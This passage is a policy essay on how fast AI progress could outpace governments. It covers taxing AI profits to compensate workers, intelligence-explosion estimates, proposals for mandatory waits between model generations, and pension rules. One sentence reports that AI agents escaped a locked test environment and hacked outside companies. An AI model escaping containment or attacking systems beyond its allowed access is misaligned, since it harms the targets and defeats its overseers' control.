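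Faster growth would supply some of the money, as Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) points out. But Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, notes that taxes on labour provide two-thirds of federal revenue. In the extreme scenario, total pay hardly changes, while capital income rises by 81 per cent. If the other third of revenue also rose by 81 per cent, total revenue would be about 27 per cent higher than without AI. Since federal revenue is now around 17 per cent of GDP, the extra money would be roughly 3.5 per cent of the larger GDP. That would cover about two-fifths of the compensation, even if all of it were spent on that.

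Tabarrok thinks Korinek and colleagues are too pessimistic about helping the workers who lose out. Over ten years, many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses rather than accountants, so fewer people will have to change occupation. The state could also move taxes from wages to spending. If workers receive 45 per cent of income and do about 45 per cent of the spending, each dollar moved saves them a dollar in wage tax and costs them 45 cents in spending tax. Moving taxes worth 5 per cent of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75 per cent of GDP.

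But that relief would go to all workers, including electricians and builders, whose pay in the extreme scenario is already a third higher than it would be without AI. Pensioners would pay the new tax on spending but gain nothing from lower taxes on wages. Tabarrok's precedents are also smaller than the 9 per cent needed. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's one-time compensation to slave owners cost roughly 5 per cent. These cases show that governments can find large sums quickly, but they don't show that voters would accept a larger bill every year.

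A lack of legal power can limit a plan as much as a lack of money. A pension ministry usually cannot create a tax on profits, and a parliament that passes a trigger into law can repeal it before it takes effect. In the invented regret table, the trigger scores 60 if wages collapse, but only 10 if parliament also blocks the new tax at the last moment. If the chance of a block is more than one in ten, the trigger's expected regret in the wage-collapse future rises above 20, the largest regret from taxing profits now in any future. Taxing profits now is then the least-regret choice.

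Parliament could also act too late. Nearly all the difference between Anthropic's three scenarios appears after 2027. If legislators waited for that difference to appear and then took two years to pass a tax, nearly one in five cognitive workers could be unemployed by the time it passed. Anthropic suggests that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, governments should also consider how quickly firms introduce it, and give them incentives to spread job losses over a longer period.

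## Proposals to slow AI so that institutions can keep up

A parliament that keeps acting too late can try to act faster or try to slow AI's progress. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies, followed by several of the companies' leaders, asked governments to make a slowdown possible. Better forecasting would not remove the problem they had in mind, because even a government that knew the exact month wages would start to fall would need time to pass a new tax.

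### A century of technology in ten years

More than a year before he bet on explosive growth, William MacAskill argued with Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably happen in less than ten years. They thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades, in which case the decade of rapid progress would come before the worker in the pension scheme retires.

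MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by estimating that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms made it roughly three times as productive each year, so training became more than ten times as effective. Computing power for running the models grew about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying ten by 2.5 gives 25. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while people do most of the research, but once AI does as much as they do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's effort.

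They then work out how much research a tenfold speed-up would need, using the same growth equation as Ord, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, research effort first has to jump to 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times its present level. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. That makes it another 29 times larger by the end of the decade, or about 620 times its present level. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort. It therefore grows about ten million-fold in a decade, which by the same equation produces more than 300 years of progress.

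Such a large margin leaves room for big errors in the estimates, but it may not be enough if progress depends mainly on slow experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case where extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do until the experiments finish. Ten million times as much research effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas do not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their conclusion is no longer clear in that case.

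A century of technological progress in a decade would also raise incomes less than it might seem. They estimate that such progress multiplied average incomes by about 2.7 over the past hundred years. Compressed into ten years, that would mean growth of about 10 per cent a year, and only if the new technology spread through the economy at once. Reaching MacAskill's 15 per cent would require a further change, such as robots that build more robots, which they also expect.

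The danger comes from technology speeding up while people think, learn and meet at their usual pace. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the past century's inventions while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers could help, but officials would still have to understand the advice, and many institutions would still run on fixed schedules. If technology advanced ten times faster, a ministry that reviews its pension scheme every five years would go through fifty years' worth of technological change between reviews.

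### What can wait for better advisers

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to leave some hard problems to very capable AI, if it is coming. Extra money spent now on searching for drugs by hand would achieve little if AI soon searches far better. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, because they expect it to arrive late in the intelligence explosion.

Some problems arise before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control whatever more capable AI came later. Some solutions take years however good AI's advice is, because countries have to negotiate treaties and officials have to learn the subject. Political terms usually last for years, so the people in office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be in office after the important decisions have been made.

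Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the AI race. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. The two countries could agree today to guarantee each other a share, but a country that had already won would have no reason to.

Many decisions about a pension scheme can wait, since a better adviser with better data could recalculate the contribution rate in 2040. Deciding who has a claim on AI's profits is more urgent, because the owners will resist a tax more strongly once they know how much they stand to lose. Scientific American reported that investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion before its June call for a way to pause AI, so some of the likely winners already have a good idea that they will profit.

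Leaving problems to later AI also assumes that the AI will do what people intend and that people will listen to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty, and that many civil servants cannot use the best AI models for sensitive work. A government could give civil servants that access now by changing its procurement and security rules.

### From an open letter to a waiting period

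On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said the pause was partly "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up" with the technology. Alignment research tries to make AI do what people intend. The blogger manton (2026) quoted this in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* and remarked that a pause would be convenient for a company whose revenue would continue while its competitors made no progress.

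In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but not to slow AI down immediately. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can switch it off.

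At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve AI and, more generally, how fast the most advanced models could be developed. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government power to block training or releases. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

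Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It also postponed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

Ord's argument shows how a compulsory minimum wait between generations would limit growth. In Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit within four years. With a three-month wait after each doubling, only three fit into the same period, and speed rises eightfold. Later doublings become almost instantaneous, but the wait limits them to about four a year, which rules out an infinite explosion but still allows 16-fold growth every year. A 14-day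 wait would allow up to 26 doublings a year.

If the law required a waiting period between generations of AI models, companies could make each generation a bigger step, or use older models to keep improving their systems during the wait. Lawmakers would have to define which models count as new and stronger in a way that prevented a company from releasing a series of small improvements that each fell below the threshold. The waiting period would apply only to AI research, so unless the law also restricted sales, firms could keep replacing office workers with the models they already had.

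### What a government can do in 90 days

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Governments sometimes act much faster than this comparison suggests.

| Institution | A quick decision | A slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020 | The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force |
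| Regulator | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, in March 2019 | The FAA took another 20 months to let it fly again |
| Court | The US Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers 15 days after the government sued, in June 1971 | A federal civil case that goes to trial usually takes more than two years to get there |

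In the quick cases, people used existing powers to do something fairly simple, such as sending out money or grounding aircraft. The slow cases involved writing detailed rules, fixing a complicated machine or establishing disputed facts.

An American agency writing a major new rule usually invites comments for 30 to 60 days. After it publishes the final version, it normally waits another 60 days before the rule takes effect. These periods add up to 90 to 120 days, however quickly officials write the rule and read the comments. Agencies can skip some steps in an emergency, but some fixed schedules still apply. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2020 the Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results. They suspect that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice contributed to the delay.

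Congress has already had one period of about 90 days to respond to the AI companies. Amodei published a first call for pacing on 12 September and a more detailed one on 30 November, 79 days later. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House between those dates, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Part of that time fell during an election campaign, and campaigns are one reason not to count on a legislature being available in any given 90 days.

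A 90-day wait could be long enough for evaluators inside the company to test a model and for an agency to block it, if the tests were ready and Congress had already given the agency that power. It would be far too short to design a new system for funding pensions, so a ministry would have to prepare one before the wait began.

The EU's AI Act shows that deadlines can be postponed even after a law has passed. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that help decide who qualifies for public benefits, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The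 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its main stated reasons were that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and that many member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that would enforce the rules. It argued that applying the duties without these would cost companies more than lawmakers had expected. So the immediate cause of the delay was slow preparation, which can happen without an unexpected advance in AI. The postponement itself took 250 days to become law and came into force less than a week before the original deadline.

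At ten times today's rate of technological change, the six and a half years between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the first duties for high-risk systems would contain about 66 years of progress. Makrehchi proposes a test: if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies, but if change overwhelms them within months, a break is more likely. The AI Act fits the slower pattern, but its timeline also suggests that the law would fall behind with little acceleration.

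Slow drug approval can sometimes help planners. Amodei wrote in June that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through regulators, and he wanted regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests. A pension ministry can currently see a life-extending drug in trials years before it lengthens many lives. Quicker approval would benefit patients but shorten that warning.

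### Whether the rules would favour the largest companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small firms that build custom models cannot. A $20 million audit, for example, would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion training run but double the cost of a $20 million one.

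A law could avoid much of this by exempting small models. The testing rules that Amodei proposed in June applied only to models above a computing power threshold. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. Congress would have to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for protecting small firms.

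Sacks has also questioned the companies' motives. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the September debate, was "orchestrated". According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, though OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on superintelligence the same day. A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so its motive is a weak reason to reject the rule, though it is a reason to have someone else write the details.

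### Whether AI's speed is the one that matters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They distinguished between better AI methods, the products built with them, and the adoption of those products, and argued that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can adapt. They recommended resilience as the main policy approach to AI's risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani argued that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They favoured institutional reform as well as resilience.

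If office workers' pay depends on how quickly firms reorganise, a wait between AI models would do little for a pension ministry. Reorganising could take years even with a model that was already good enough. The ministry would do better to work on collecting taxes from new kinds of income and getting benefits to people who lose their jobs.

The argument applies best to effects that depend on many people changing how they work. Max More likewise argued in 1998 that slow institutions would slow a superintelligence down. But an attacker can use AI against an institution that has not adopted it. Axios reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found security flaws that went unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Slow adoption would give the ministry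 years to prepare for falling wages, but no warning of an attack on its pension payment system.

Resilience is the more useful remedy there, because a back-up payment system works whether the attack comes from this year's AI or a much stronger one. Pacing and resilience can also support each other. Delay gives organisations more time to repair their systems, although this helps only if they use the time for repairs.

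### Forecasts that change what happens

Kapoor's group and advocates of a slowdown both treat AI's course as something people can influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that forecasts of a singularity also influence it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. This break could come before the technological singularity, and people could then speed up AI, restrict it or prevent the technological singularity altogether.

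The sociologist Robert Merton's classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a rumour that a bank is about to fail. If enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, even a sound bank will fail. A singularity forecast can have the opposite effect, by alarming people enough to stop what it predicts. The employees who signed the July letter believed that AI companies might be close to automating research, and asked for tools that could delay the consequences.

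Forecasting is still possible, but the forecaster has to account for the public's response. Suppose a singularity has a 40 per cent chance of happening by 2050 if nobody reacts, and that people respond to a published forecast of p by reducing the chance to 0.4 × (1 − p/2). A forecast of 40 per cent would then be wrong, because the response would lower the chance to 32 per cent. To stay correct after publication, the forecast must satisfy p = 0.4 × (1 − p/2), which gives one third. If the forecast instead made countries race, raising the chance to 0.4 × (1 + p/2), the correct forecast would be 50 per cent.

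It is hard to know which way people will react and how strongly. Jedlička thinks social upheavals are notoriously difficult to predict, even for those involved, and acknowledges that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects different responses in the United States, China and the EU, whose institutions have different histories.

Slowing AI would also make it harder to tell whether forecasts of very fast growth had been right. If Congress slowed AI and growth stayed below 15 per cent until 2034, Moll would win the bet, but MacAskill might still have been right about what would have happened without the law. A pension ministry should therefore be careful about concluding from a decade without such growth that it can stop preparing.

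### Who can set the pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is likely if companies keep expanding AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down". The pace therefore depends partly on policy, but few people can change it.

A company that slows down alone soon loses its lead. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin noted that the day before the delay became public, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, yet gain by going faster whatever the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline. A law that binds every American company would remove it within the United States.

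Competition between countries would remain even if a national law slowed AI development. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of foreign rivals, and a US law adds 90 days to each generation of models. If the rivals do not wait too, the lead disappears after three generations. A country that insists on staying ahead can therefore slow down on its own by a total of about nine months, the length of its lead. It could slow down for somewhat longer if its rivals make progress partly by copying its models, since they would slow down too.

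Amodei would keep restrictions on exports to China to protect the lead, while seeking China's cooperation on AI safety. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a joint slowdown would require each to check what the other was training. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that both sides guarantee each other a share of the benefits. This would make cheating less tempting, though a government that doubted the guarantee would still have a reason to race. The pair also warn that if some countries held back the rapid building of power stations, robots and factories, a few others could go ahead and gain a large advantage.

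Most planners have to take the pace of AI development as given. A pension ministry cannot change it, and a country without a leading AI company can do so only by persuading others. The United States acting alone could probably delay AI development by months, while the United States and China together might delay it by years.

Any ministry can still make its own rules respond faster. Since 2001, Swedish law has included a formula that automatically reduces pension increases when the public pension system's liabilities exceed its assets. The pensions agency first applied it in 2010, after the financial crisis. Parliament had softened the formula the year before to spread the cuts over several years, but it did not have to design a rescue from scratch. A formula like this can react within a year or two, however fast AI is moving, but it can respond only in the way it was designed to. If wages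 collapsed while profits soared, it would cut pensions when the country could best afford to raise them.
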